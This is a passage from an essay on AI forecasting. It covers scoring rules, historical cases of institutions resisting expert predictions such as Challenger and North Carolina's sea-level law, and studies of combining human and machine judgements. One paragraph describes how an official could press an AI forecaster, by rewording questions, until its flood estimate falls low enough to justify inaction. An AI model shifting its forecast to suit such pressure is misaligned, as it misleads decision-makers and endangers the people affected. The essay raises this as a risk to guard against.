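Even the choice of a scoring rule involves values. The Brier score barely penalizes mistakes about rare events. It treats forecasting a 1% chance of a flood when the true chance is 5% as a smaller error than forecasting 55% when the true chance is 50%. A logarithmic score, like the one Metaculus uses to compare bots with professionals, penalizes the first error about eight times as heavily as the second. Both scores reward honest forecasts, but a company that trains its system on the Brier score has in effect decided that underestimating rare disasters is not very serious.

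Jeffrey's reply therefore works for the most important value judgement, how likely a harm must be before somebody acts, but smaller value judgements remain in the forecast. Users can deal with many of these if the forecaster tells them what counts as the event, how long the system searched and which errors its training penalized most.

### Describing the options without choosing

Alexander suggests a similar division of labour for chatbots. If someone asks how to vote in a presidential election, he thinks the AI should describe what the country might look like under each candidate and discuss with the user which future is better, but not recommend a candidate. It might tell someone who asks whether to get married that there is an 85% chance of divorce within five years, but it wouldn't tell them whether to marry.

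This would suit both men in the district. The shopkeeper would learn that he was wrong about the embankment, and the widower would get an accurate estimate of his risk without a lecture. But an AI can influence a choice without recommending anything. Hearing that the house has an 80% chance of staying dry may feel different from hearing that it has a 20% chance of flooding. The AI also has to choose which results to mention. A description of two presidencies that covered the economy but left out wars would favour a candidate who was better only on the economy. It would help if the AI first asked users what they care about, and let them ask about the rest.

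The proposal also requires comparing two presidencies, which takes causal forecasts about a whole society over several years. AI systems have earned the least trust in this kind of forecast. An honest answer might often be that the system can't tell how the two futures would differ on the issue the user cares about most.

Some people will want a recommendation anyway. The widower could say he would accept a 2% risk of drowning but not a 10% risk, and ask the system to tell him when to leave. The system would then be applying his values, and he could change the limit whenever he liked.

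Nobody can leave the decision about the bank to "the user" in this way, because the farmers and the people in the district are all users and want different things. The system could forecast the damage to each side under each option, which would at least stop them arguing about what the river will do. The council would still have to decide how much flooding the farmers may impose on their neighbours to save a harvest.

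## How have institutions treated expert predictions they found unacceptable?

The council by the river would probably get its forecasts from people it employs or pays, so it could do more than disagree. It could demand more proof, forbid officials to use a figure, or close the office that produced it. Governments and agencies have done all of this to human forecasters. The cases below involve no AI, but the managers and politicians in them also had to decide whether to believe an unwelcome prediction and whether to act on it.

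### Making the experts prove it

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, learned that the temperature at the Florida launch pad might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. NASA planned to launch the shuttle Challenger the next morning. Rubber rings called O-rings sealed the joints in each booster, and cold rubber is stiff and slow to close a gap. The engineer Roger Boisjoly compared using cold O-rings to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

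On the coldest earlier launch, when the O-rings were at 53°F, hot gas had blown black soot past some of them. Thiokol's engineers therefore advised NASA not to launch with O-rings any colder than that. The report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident describes the conference call that followed. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April.

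Thiokol's managers talked privately for about thirty minutes, while Boisjoly and a colleague kept objecting. One manager told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend launching. The next morning a joint in the right-hand booster failed, and all seven astronauts died.

Lund told the Commission that NASA had always made the company prove it was ready to fly. But that evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," and the company couldn't.

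Demanding proof of disaster before delaying a launch in effect sets the threshold for delay close to 100%. The right threshold was surely far lower, since Thiokol had suggested in the first call that day waiting only until noon or the afternoon. If a day's delay is a thousandth as bad as losing a shuttle and its crew, delay is worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster is above 0.1%. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, also pointed out that five of the seals held that morning, so any supposed proof that they would all fail would have been wrong.

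NASA's managers did have arguments. When they asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he didn't have the data. Gas had also leaked past a seal on a launch at 75°F, which suggested to them that cold wasn't the cause. And the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. But even if each launch had a one-in-ten chance of disaster, 24 straight successes would happen about 8% of the time.

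The warm launch misled people because they compared it only with other launches that had damaged seals. Looking at all the earlier flights, the Commission found damage on three of the 20 with O-rings at 66°F or above and on all four of the colder ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was less than 1 in 200. This would have been strong evidence against the claim that temperature didn't matter, though it doesn't give the probability of losing a shuttle.

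The disagreement also never reached the people in charge of the launch. A NASA manager on the call decided not to report it to more senior officials, and four of them, including the launch director, testified that they hadn't heard about Thiokol's objections. The Commission concluded that Thiokol had reversed itself at NASA's urging "to accommodate a major customer". Mulloy denied telling the company to reconsider.

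### Restricting a forecast by law

North Carolina's legislature limited how the state could use a forecast of sea-level rise. The N.C. Coastal Resources Commission Science Panel's *North Carolina Sea-Level Rise Assessment Report* (2010) estimated that the sea would rise by 15 to 55 inches along the state's coast by 2100. For the low figure, the panel assumed that the current rate at one tide gauge would continue. For the high figure, it used a method that links sea level to global temperature. The panel recommended planning for 39 inches, or one metre.

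A forecast of sea level rise was dropped from North Carolina's draft planning policy after developers and some coastal counties objected, according to Coastal Review's *5 Misconceptions About Sea Level Rise* (2012). The N.C. Department of Environmental Quality lists critiques from Carteret County and from NC-20, a group with its own science adviser. Good Morning America's *North Carolina Bans Latest Science Rising Sea Level* reports that residents and developers feared higher home insurance costs. The panel that made the forecast considered the objections and unanimously stood by its findings.

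The North Carolina General Assembly then took up *House Bill 819*, a draft of which restricted local ordinances as well as state rules. Earlier versions also required the state to use only historical data and a straight-line projection, which would have ruled out any acceleration in sea level rise. The final bill dropped that requirement and passed the House by 68 votes to 43, according to Coastal Review's *Sea Level Rise Debate Brings Curtain Down* (2012).

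The North Carolina General Assembly's *An Act to Study and Modify Certain Coastal Management Policies* (2012) barred state agencies from setting a rate of sea-level change for regulatory purposes before July 2016, but let counties and towns set their own. It also ordered the panel to update its report and review every hypothesis, including that the sea might fall, and the commission to study the costs and benefits of having sea-level rules. In *Gov. Perdue Takes Action on Remaining Four Bills* (2012), Gov. Bev Perdue's office announced that she would let the bill become law without her signature. She said the state should not ignore science, but that the bill let local governments use their own studies.

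The final act kept the state from basing regulations on a forecast for four years, but it didn't stop anyone from making or publishing one. The comedian Stephen Colbert joked that the legislators had made an unwelcome scientific result illegal, which was a fairer description of the early drafts.

The scientists had made their forecast easier to attack by combining it with advice. They used the fastest current rate of rise to give planners a buffer, so their figure of 39 inches partly reflected a judgement about how cautious to be. A developer could have accepted the range of 15 to 55 inches and still thought 39 was too cautious for a beach house that would last forty years. The commission had also asked for figures for 2025, 2050 and 2075, but the scientists warned against estimating the rise for particular years because nobody knew whether it would accelerate steadily. The warning was honest,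 but it meant that nobody could check the forecast's accuracy early.

For the update, the commission limited the panel's forecast to 30 years. The N.C. Coastal Resources Commission Science Panel's *North Carolina Sea Level Rise Assessment Report* (2015) projected a rise of 1.9 to 10.6 inches by 2045, depending on the place and the method. Over 30 years, sea level rises by about the same amount whether greenhouse-gas emissions are high or low, so the shorter period removed much of the dispute. But it also left out most of the rise, and roads and buildings can last much longer than 30 years. One of the panel's new members was Greg Rudolph, who had written Carteret County's memo on the disputed policy.

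Later evidence mostly supports the scientists. The panel's *North Carolina Sea Level Rise 2024 Science Update* (2024) reports that tide gauges now show the expected acceleration, and projects a rise of 12 to 17 inches in the south-eastern United States between 2000 and 2050. Extending the gauge rates from the 2010 report in a straight line gives only about 4 to 8 inches over the same period. The straight-line method in the early drafts of the law therefore looks badly wrong, though the projections for 2050 can't be checked yet.

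The critics may have been partly right about the 39 inches. The panel now considers a rise of more than 3 feet by 2100 unlikely, but can't rule one out. It repeats a federal estimate that the chance of a global rise of more than a metre is below 5% if the world warms by 3°C, and almost 25% if it warms by 5°C. These figures leave out some poorly understood ways ice sheets could collapse. Somebody building a hospital would plan for a 5% risk that the owner of a beach hut could reasonably ignore.

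### Cancelling the method

The US Defense Department cancelled the Policy Analysis Market before it produced any forecasts. DARPA, the department's research agency, had funded research on prediction markets since 2001. According to MSNBC (2003), traders would have bought contracts on events in the Middle East, some running a year and a half into the future, and users could have asked for conditional forecasts, such as how stable Syria would be if the United States became more involved in the region.

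On 28 July 2003, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan held a news conference to denounce the Pentagon's planned prediction market. Wyden called it "a federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism", as *A Case for Terror Futures?* (2003) reports. The Pentagon cancelled the market the next day. It had planned to spend $8 million on it through 2005, according to Nextgov's *DOD's misguided bet on the future* (2003).

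Robin Hanson, who had helped design the market, blamed its cancellation on unfortunate examples on the project's website, including the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. He also argued that ordinary intelligence work has moral problems of its own, since agencies often pay unsavoury people for information.

The senators thought it was wrong to let people profit from murder, and a market with large stakes might even reward somebody for carrying out an attack. Their objection had little to do with accuracy. The risk of rewarding an attack was small at the start, because the first traders would be a hundred testers with $100 each. The organizers could also have dropped the assassination contracts and kept the questions about political stability. By cancelling everything, the Pentagon lost the chance to learn whether the market could forecast such things better than its analysts.

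In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, revived the idea in a form that offended fewer people. It started a forecasting tournament in which volunteers gave probabilities for world events and researchers scored their accuracy. Some questions concerned wars and deaths, but nobody had to bet money on the answers. The best volunteers became the first superforecasters.

### Going ahead without a forecast

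A government can also avoid an unwelcome forecast by not asking for one. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), an official but independent body, forecasts the economy and the public finances, normally alongside each budget. On 23 September 2022, the chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced tax cuts worth about £45 billion a year without an OBR forecast. Richard Hughes, who then chaired the OBR, later told members of parliament that it had sent Kwarteng a draft forecast on his first day in office and had offered to update it in time for the announcement, but Kwarteng didn't take up the offer.

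The government said it needed to move quickly and would publish a full forecast later. The prime minister, Liz Truss, had also campaigned against what she called Treasury orthodoxy and believed tax cuts would make the economy grow faster than official economists expected.

Investors sold the pound and British government bonds, and the Bank of England had to buy bonds to calm the market. Truss dismissed Kwarteng within three weeks. His successor reversed most of the tax cuts, and Truss announced her resignation soon afterwards.

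The OBR had published no forecast of the plan, so these events cannot show whether it would have been right. The reversal also means that nobody can know whether the tax cuts would have produced the growth Truss promised. It is unclear how much of the panic came from the missing forecast, since an honest one might have alarmed investors just as much by showing how much the government would have to borrow. Bank of England researchers later attributed at least half of the fall in bond prices to forced sales by pension funds, which had made risky investments that few people had noticed.

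Parliament responded with the Budget Responsibility Act 2024. Before a minister announces fiscally significant measures to parliament, the Treasury must ask the OBR for an assessment. If the Treasury doesn't ask, the OBR must produce one anyway. The accompanying rules set the threshold for "fiscally significant" at 1% of national income, well below the size of Kwarteng's tax cuts. Temporary measures in an emergency are exempt.

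A chancellor can still reject the OBR's assessment and cut taxes, but the act makes it harder to do so without the public seeing what the forecasters thought. That seems sensible, because elected ministers' right to take risks that economists dislike doesn't entitle them to hide the size of those risks.

### Closing the forecasting office

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, announced that she was closing the Strategic Futures Group. This small office wrote *Global Trends*, a public report issued every four years on how the world might change over roughly the next two decades. Gabbard's office said a draft of the next edition violated professional standards of analysis and promoted a political agenda at odds with the president's national security priorities.

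Defenders of the group answered that most intelligence analysts work on current events, and that the government needs some people to look further ahead. Earlier editions had covered climate change and pandemics, which most agencies had little reason to think about day to day.

Gabbard's office accused the analysts of using bad methods and of producing a forecast that conflicted with the president's priorities. Only the first accusation, if true, would be a reason to doubt the forecast, because the president's priorities may rest on a mistake about the future. The office didn't publish the draft with its announcement, so outsiders couldn't check the accusation about methods.

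The group's record couldn't settle the matter either. *Global Trends* mostly described possible futures without giving them probabilities. One of several futures imagined in the 2017 edition included a pandemic in 2023 that sharply reduced international travel. That detail looks impressive after Covid-19, but readers can't tell how likely the analysts thought it was. If they had published a few dozen probabilities every four years, both sides would have had a record to argue about. Without one, Gabbard could dismiss the group as political and its supporters could call it far-sighted without either side having to score its forecasts.

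### Disagreeing on the record

The US Federal Reserve has kept both sides' forecasts in a long-running disagreement between its staff economists and the committee that sets interest rates. The staff forecast inflation, unemployment and growth for the committee, whose members see these forecasts and then make their own. The Fed publishes the members' forecasts first and the staff's some years later, so anyone can check which were more accurate.

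In *The FOMC versus the Staff* (2008), Christina and David Romer compared the forecasts that the Federal Reserve's policy committee made twice a year from 1979 to 2001 with those of its staff. They calculated how much weight to give each forecast to best predict the outcome. For inflation and unemployment, the best weight was almost exactly zero for the committee and one for the staff, which suggests that the committee's judgement added little to the staff's forecasts. If the staff expected inflation of 4% and the committee expected 3%, for example, the best forecast was about 4%. The results for economic growth were less clear.

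The Romers also found that these disagreements helped predict unusual changes in interest rates, so the committee seems to have acted on its own forecasts and not merely published them. Bail judges showed a similar pattern, except that here the experts were overriding other people.

In 2012, Martin Ellison and Thomas Sargent defended the committee by arguing that its members were forecasting what would happen if the staff's model went wrong in a damaging way, rather than the most likely outcome. The members knew the model might be wrong, so they chose interest rates that would work tolerably well even then. On this account, it is a mistake to judge their forecasts by whether they were more accurate than the staff's.

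If Ellison and Sargent are right, the committee mixed its caution about policy into its forecasts of the economy, as the North Carolina panel did with its 39-inch figure. That may have led to good decisions, but it misled anyone who read the published forecasts as what the committee expected to happen. The committee could have avoided this by publishing both the outcome it expected and the one it was guarding against.

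Part of the gap between the members' and the staff's forecasts may also come from different assumptions about policy. Each member assumes the committee will adopt the policy he or she favours, while the staff make their own assumption about interest rates. The comparison covers fewer than 50 rounds of forecasts, all from one period. Economists can still argue about these problems in detail because the Fed wrote down both sets of forecasts before anybody knew the outcome, but they can't do the same for Kwarteng's tax cuts.

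### When NASA was right to reject a number

Most of these stories make the experts look good, partly because of how people choose them. Warnings that came to nothing don't lead to public inquiries, so people are less likely to hear about them.

Suppose an agency receives 1,000 warnings of disaster, each with a well-calibrated probability of 5%, and ignores them all. About 50 disasters follow. Investigators who study those 50 will find that an expert predicted every one and that managers ignored the warning. They will never look at the other 950 cases. A 5% chance of disaster is often worth acting on, so ignoring the warnings may still have been a terrible policy, but the investigators can't establish this from the 50 disasters alone.

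Early in the Apollo programme, NASA asked General Electric to calculate the chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them home. Trudy Bell and Karl Esch reported in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 1989 that the company's estimate was less than 5%. NASA's administrator thought the figure would do irreparable harm if it became public, and he stopped the work.

NASA then attempted seven landings and succeeded in six. The exception was Apollo 13, whose crew came home safely without landing. If each attempt had had a 5% chance of success, the probability of six or more successes would have been about one in ten million. The administrator was right not to abandon the programme because of this forecast.

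Engineers spent years improving the spacecraft after General Electric made its calculation, so the low estimate could have been accurate for the early design. It could also have helped them see which parts most needed work.

NASA's own guide to risk assessment says the disappointing result discouraged the agency from calculating risks in this way until after the Challenger accident. It was reasonable to reject one bad number, but giving up on numbers altogether left NASA without a good way to discuss danger. When its managers asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern about the O-rings, the agency had avoided such calculations for two decades.

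Hindsight also changes how people remember what they knew. In experiments the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people told how a historical event turned out thought that outcome had been much more predictable than people who hadn't been told. Hindsight may also have affected the Challenger testimony. The launch director said he would never have launched had he known about the 53°F limit. William Lucas, who ran the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, was more careful, saying he would have had a different attitude if he had known what he heard in testimony that week. But he had known before the launch that some people at Thiokol had at first advised against it, and he hadn't passed this on.

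NASA formally restricted shuttle flights because of the O-rings in July 1985, but Mulloy waived the restriction six times in a row before Challenger. The shuttle came back each time, so each waiver seemed justified at the time. If Challenger had come back too, probably only the people who took part in the argument on the eve of its launch would know about it.

To judge more fairly how institutions treat forecasts, investigators could collect every warning an agency received over some period, before looking at what happened next. They could then see how often the warnings came true and what acting on all of them would have cost. The Romers came close to this, because they used every forecast in their period and not just the ones before a recession. This is much harder for disasters, because many warnings are spoken or buried in memos, and few contain a number.

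### Why organizations resist forecasts

In a June 2026 discussion, Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, said that high-status forecasters have little incentive to make explicit numerical forecasts because "the best they can do is tie" (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). A famous economist who beats an unknown forecaster only confirms what everyone assumed, but he may lose his reputation if the unknown wins.

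Experts can protect themselves with vague language, which lets them claim to have been right whatever happens. Tetlock gave the example of "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. If an expert calls a flood a distinct possibility, an official who evacuates at a 10% chance would know to evacuate, but one whose threshold is 50% would learn almost nothing from the warning.

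Numerical forecasts are also risky for the person who receives them. If the official by the river reads a forecast of 20%, keeps people at home and the district floods, there will be a record that he knew the risk. If somebody had only mentioned "some concern about the river", he could say nobody had really warned him. If he evacuates, it will probably look like a false alarm. An organization that judges its staff by outcomes rather than by what they knew at the time gives them a reason to prefer vague forecasts or none.

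Juliette Kayyem, a former homeland security official who took part in the same discussion, thinks disaster managers should be judged by the harm they avoid. If 4,000 people die in a disaster that could have killed 100,000, she counts the response as a success. That is a better standard, but it requires a causal forecast of how many people would have died without the manager's actions. Critics can see the 4,000 deaths and may not believe the forecast.

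Some resistance to forecasts has causes other than self-protection. Forecasters who have worked with governments often complain that they spend weeks on the exact wording of a question that no official had asked. Officials may not know which risks to worry about, and an accurate probability for the wrong risk doesn't help them. A minister's staff may remove percentages from a briefing because they look too technical. The British government and the US intelligence services have both set up internal forecasting markets and later closed them.

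A prediction market might accurately predict which of two rivals will buy a company, but an investor who owns shares in that company wants to know how each deal would affect their value. The designers of the Policy Analysis Market understood this better than many of their successors, because their conditional contracts would have let officials ask what might happen if the United States changed its policy. Ezra Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, similarly said in the discussion with Tetlock that he thinks researchers should start with the questions policymakers care about instead of the academic literature.

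Some forecasters reply that their work influences more decisions than outsiders realize, since governments and AI companies often ask them to keep it confidential. This may well be true, but the public has to take their word for it, even though forecasters tell everyone else to document this kind of claim.

Even when forecasters answer the right question, the accuracy of their forecasts may matter less than the disagreement they expose. Two advisers who both call a flood "quite likely" may leave a meeting believing they agree. If one writes down 30% and the other 70%, they will have to explain the difference, and may discover that only one of them knows the embankment has been raised. This can help a decision-maker even if neither forecast is especially good.

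AI forecasters remove some of these obstacles. They have no reputation to protect, so officials can get a number from them when a professor won't give one. Their forecasts are also cheap enough that officials can ask the exact question they face, including what would happen under each option, and change it when their plans change.

But the people who receive the forecast still have careers to protect, and they can press a cheap AI forecaster to change its answer, as NASA's managers pressed Thiokol. An official who dislikes a 20% forecast can ask the system to reconsider, point out the evidence on his side, and reword the question until the answer falls below 10%. He then has a document that supports keeping people at home, and the system won't resign or complain to a commission afterwards. A council could guard against this by storing every version of the question and every answer where the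 official can't delete them.

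## How should human and machine judgements be combined when they differ?

People who combine their judgement with a machine's often do worse than if they had relied entirely on whichever was better. If the official by the river puts the chance of a flood at 5% and the system puts it at 20%, acting on the average of 12.5% may be worse than using the estimate of the better forecaster.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis in 2024 of 106 experiments that each compared people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, note that the losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to make a decision. They also cite an older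 review in which people with AI performed best in only 16 of 53 articles.

People and the AI together tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI to begin with. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right only 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. One explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. Later studies have examined more closely the mistakes people make when using advice, and whether a different procedure would help.

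### Averaging in every case

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) argue that people's main mistake when averaging their own judgement with a machine's prediction is to give the prediction roughly the same weight every time, whether or not they have information the machine lacks.

Suppose that on two nights the official estimates 5% and the system forecasts 20%. On the first night, he just finds 20% hard to believe. On the second, he knows about the raised embankment, which by the earlier calculation should lower the system's 20% to about 6%.

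| | First night (a hunch) | Second night (the embankment) |
|---|---|---|
| System's forecast | 20% | 20% |
| Official's own estimate | 5% | 5% |
| Average of the two | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Best estimate | 20% | 6% |

The average is wrong on both nights, and on the second it leads him to evacuate when he should let people stay. A different weight doesn't solve the problem. If he gives his own estimate only a tenth of the weight, he gets 18.5% on both nights, which is nearly right on the first and three times too high on the second. He needs to follow the system unless he has something to add, and then move a long way from it.

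Balakrishnan and colleagues asked people online to predict demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Participants tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights each time, which raised their prediction errors by 20–61%. In a second experiment, the researchers told people which facts the algorithm used, but not how it combined them, and errors fell by 25%. This makes sense, because people can't tell which of their information the algorithm lacks unless they know what it already has. In a third experiment, the researchers encouraged people to adjust the algorithm's prediction using only information it lacked, rather than weigh the two predictions against each other, and errors fell by 34%.

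An organization can get a similar effect by changing the question it asks. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (2021) compares asking people for a complete forecast with asking only how much their private information should change the algorithm's prediction. The second question led to more accurate predictions, because people are inconsistent when they process facts the algorithm has already handled. The advantage shrinks if they are also inconsistent in how they use their private information. So the town should ask the official only how much the embankment changes the system's forecast, which already accounts for rainfall.

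This advice conflicts a little with an earlier remedy, in which Dietvorst and colleagues got more people to use a model by letting them make small adjustments to its forecasts. Limiting adjustments is useful when people have only hunches. But it is harmful when an official has seen the embankment and needs to lower the forecast from 20% to 6%, but may move it by only two points.

Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave an AI's information too little weight compared with their own (abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration*, 2023). The radiologists also failed to allow for the overlap between the two, so they in effect counted some of the evidence twice. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can unlearn these habits, a hospital should give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with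 AI help.

### A second person to break the tie

Another option is not to show people the AI's advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer either, decides between them.

Berger and colleagues compared the tie-breaker with ordinary AI advice on ten existing datasets, on topics including skin cancer, colonoscopies, faked videos, news headlines and predictions of who would be arrested again. The tie-breaker did better on all ten, by 4.45 percentage points in the pooled results. The person and the AI disagreed in about 34 of every 100 cases. The table explains the tie-breaker's advantage by showing how many of those 34 each method got right, which I calculated from the average rates that Berger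 and colleagues report.

| | AI right, person wrong (21 cases) | AI wrong, person right (13 cases) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides after seeing the AI's advice | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| Second person breaks the tie | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21.0 |
| Always follow the AI | 21 | 0 | 21 |

People who saw the advice had already given an answer, unlike the tie-breaker, and mostly stuck to it. This protected them when the AI was wrong, but they also rejected two thirds of its useful corrections.

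The last row, which I added, makes the result less impressive because it shows that, on average, the tie-breaker did no better than following the AI would have. The tie-breaker did beat the AI in some of the datasets, but much of its advantage over ordinary advice came from adopting the AI's judgement more often when it differed from the human's. A hospital that wants a human to approve every diagnosis might still choose the tie-breaker, because it is about as accurate as following the AI and doesn't hand the decision to a machine.

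Using a human tie-breaker also adds work, since a second person had to step in for between 22% and 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Berger and colleagues suggest reserving the most skilled people as tie-breakers, because the gains were much larger when the tie-breaker was good. When people were barely better than chance, as with fake hotel reviews, adding a second person helped little, and some forms of AI advice with explanations worked better.

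Berger and colleagues simulated the procedure by pairing judgements that people had already made alone, so their study doesn't show that it works in a live setting. The "tie-breakers" in the simulation didn't know there was a tie. A real tie-breaker would know that the case was disputed, and might guess which answer came from the machine.

The procedure also needs yes-or-no answers, which can mix up the forecast with the decision. If the official votes to stay because he thinks a flood is unlikely, and a hydrologist votes to stay because she thinks evacuations are cruel, the town learns very little about the chance of a flood from counting their votes. Everybody should apply the same decision threshold, or the town should ask the tie-breaker for a probability.

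### Asking people only what the machine can't tell

Human attention is scarce, so it makes sense to use it where it adds the most. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) worked out which parts of a judgement to send to a person when a language model has already assessed all of them.

The questions to send to a person are those where no correction to the model's scores would reproduce human judgements, provided the answers also affect the final result. The size of the disagreement is a poor way to choose them. Suppose a model scores three papers 8, 7 and 6 for originality, and human reviewers score them 6, 5 and 4. Subtracting two from each of the model's scores gives the human scores, so there is no need to ask a person. If the model scores all three papers 7 for rigour while the reviewers give them 9, 6 and 3, no correction can recover the differences the reviewers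 found.

Tan and colleagues tried this on up to 3,408 papers submitted to an AI conference. They split peer review into ten aspects and predicted each paper's average score from the model's assessments plus human judgements on three aspects. The predictions were almost as accurate as those with human judgements on all ten, and the average errors were within 0.013 points of each other on a ten-point scale. Choosing the three aspects by importance alone, or by the size of the disagreement, gave substantially worse predictions.

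However, no reviewer answered only three questions. Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract the human judgements from reviews people had already written, and they admit that this probably makes the errors look smaller than they would be in practice. The best rule also picked the same three aspects for every paper, so the result shows that an organization can shorten its questionnaire, but not yet that a system can tell which individual cases need a human.

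McLaughlin and Spiess changed the machine's advice to suit what people already know. In their online experiment, 1,083 people played a hiring game with 25 applicants. Players knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type. The engineering applicants were all good, so players needed no help with them, but the sales and communications applicants were hard to judge.

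One version of the algorithm gave the recommendation most likely to be right for each personality type. Another gave the best recommendation for applicants of each type who were not engineers. For one type, the second version recommended against hiring even though most applicants of that type were good, because the good ones were mainly engineers.

| | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Players without advice | 69.5% |
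| Best possible algorithm alone | 76% |
| Players with the most accurate algorithm | 76.2% |
| Players with the algorithm that ignored engineers | 81.6% |

The second algorithm made worse decisions on its own but was a better adviser to players. They overrode 26% of its recommendations, compared with 20% for the first, so an organization that chose the algorithm its staff overrode less often would have picked the worse adviser.

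The game made this unusually easy because the designers knew exactly what the players knew, and the players could look up how the algorithm worked and how the two kinds of information fitted together. The builders of a flood system can't know in advance that one official will have seen workmen on the embankment, but they could find out what officials generally know, such as which roads are open, and concentrate on what officials don't know.

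### Showing the machine's reasons

People might also make better use of a prediction if they could see the reasons for it. Tian Lu and Yingjie Zhang (2025) tested this in a field experiment at a microloan company, and *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* lists their paper as an example of how humans and algorithms can complement each other. Loan evaluators made better decisions when they had plenty of information about the applicant and could also see the algorithm's reasons, because they could check those reasons against what they knew. For example, if an algorithm favours a loan because the applicant has a steady income, an evaluator who has just read that she lost her job can see that the reason no longer holds.

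The wider evidence on explanations is less encouraging. Four of Berger and colleagues' datasets included AI advice with explanations, in 16 versions altogether. The tie-breaker, who saw no explanations, was more accurate than people with explained advice in 11 versions and less accurate in only three. Expert dermatologists did no better with explained advice than with plain advice. Explanations also didn't reliably help people tell good advice from bad.

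I suspect the difference depends on whether the reader has anything to compare the explanation with. The loan staff had the application in front of them. A heat map over a photograph of a mole shows which parts of the image influenced the algorithm, but a dermatologist may have no independent way to tell whether those were the right parts. So the most useful thing an AI forecaster could show the official may be a list of the facts it used and their dates, which would let him see immediately that its map of the embankment was a year old.

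### Does it matter which model people see?

Two systems with equally good records can give different answers about the same case, as FutureSearch's and Preseen's did about the treaty. Someone who sees only one answer cannot tell how much it depends on which company built the system. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested whether this kind of uncertainty affects decisions at a selective American university.

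The researchers built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission on a scale from 1 to 10. One was trained on one year of past decisions and the other on two. The models were about equally accurate but gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each application, the researchers showed admissions officers the score from one model, chosen at random.

An applicant's chance of admission was 0.42 percentage points higher when officers saw the more favourable of the two scores, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Larger gaps between the scores didn't have a consistently larger effect. Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions hardly depended on which model's score they saw.

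That may be a little too strong. Only about 4% of the applicants whose scores differed got in, and by my calculation the margin of error runs from about −0.2 to +1.1 percentage points. The experiment rules out a large effect, but at the top of that range a lucky score would improve an applicant's chances by about a quarter, which an applicant would care about.

It also can't show whether the officers were right to be unmoved by the score. If they discounted it because they learned more from the essays, they were doing what Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend. If they barely considered it, they protected applicants from the models' quirks only by also ignoring any useful information the models provided. The officers never saw both scores or a warning that the models disagreed, so we don't know how they would respond if told about the uncertainty.

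### What it takes to beat both

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out exactly when a person and a machine together will be more accurate than either alone. They begin with yes-or-no questions and assume that, when the two agree, the final answer is the one they agreed on. The combination then beats both if and only if two things are true:

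- When the final answer sides with the person against the machine, it is right more often than wrong.
- When the final answer sides with the machine against the person, it is right more often than wrong.

Each correct override adds one right answer to the machine's total, and each mistaken one removes one, so the person improves on the machine only if most of the overrides are correct. The second condition applies the same reasoning to the person. Neither condition includes the overall accuracy of the person or the machine, though a very accurate machine makes the first much harder to meet.

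Suppose a machine breaks ties between two people who are each right 70% of the time, and all three make mistakes independently. If the machine is right 80% of the time, the procedure is right 82.6% of the time, which is better than either person or the machine alone. If the machine is right 90% of the time, the procedure is right only 86.8% of the time, so the town would do better to use the machine alone. The break-even point is a machine that is right about 84% of the time. Above that, when both people disagree with the machine, the machine is more likely to be right.

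Campagner and colleagues checked their conditions against seven medical studies in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer (the AI was simulated in five studies) and then made a final decision. I calculated the last column from their counts.

| | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Doctors right when they stood by their answer against the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding, on endoscopy videos | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
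| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

The combination did best in the last three, where the doctors were usually right when they disagreed with the AI and kept to their own judgement. The doctors in those three had also been slightly better than the AI to begin with, which fits the 2024 meta-analysis. The gain was largest for spinal X-rays, but that study was the smallest.

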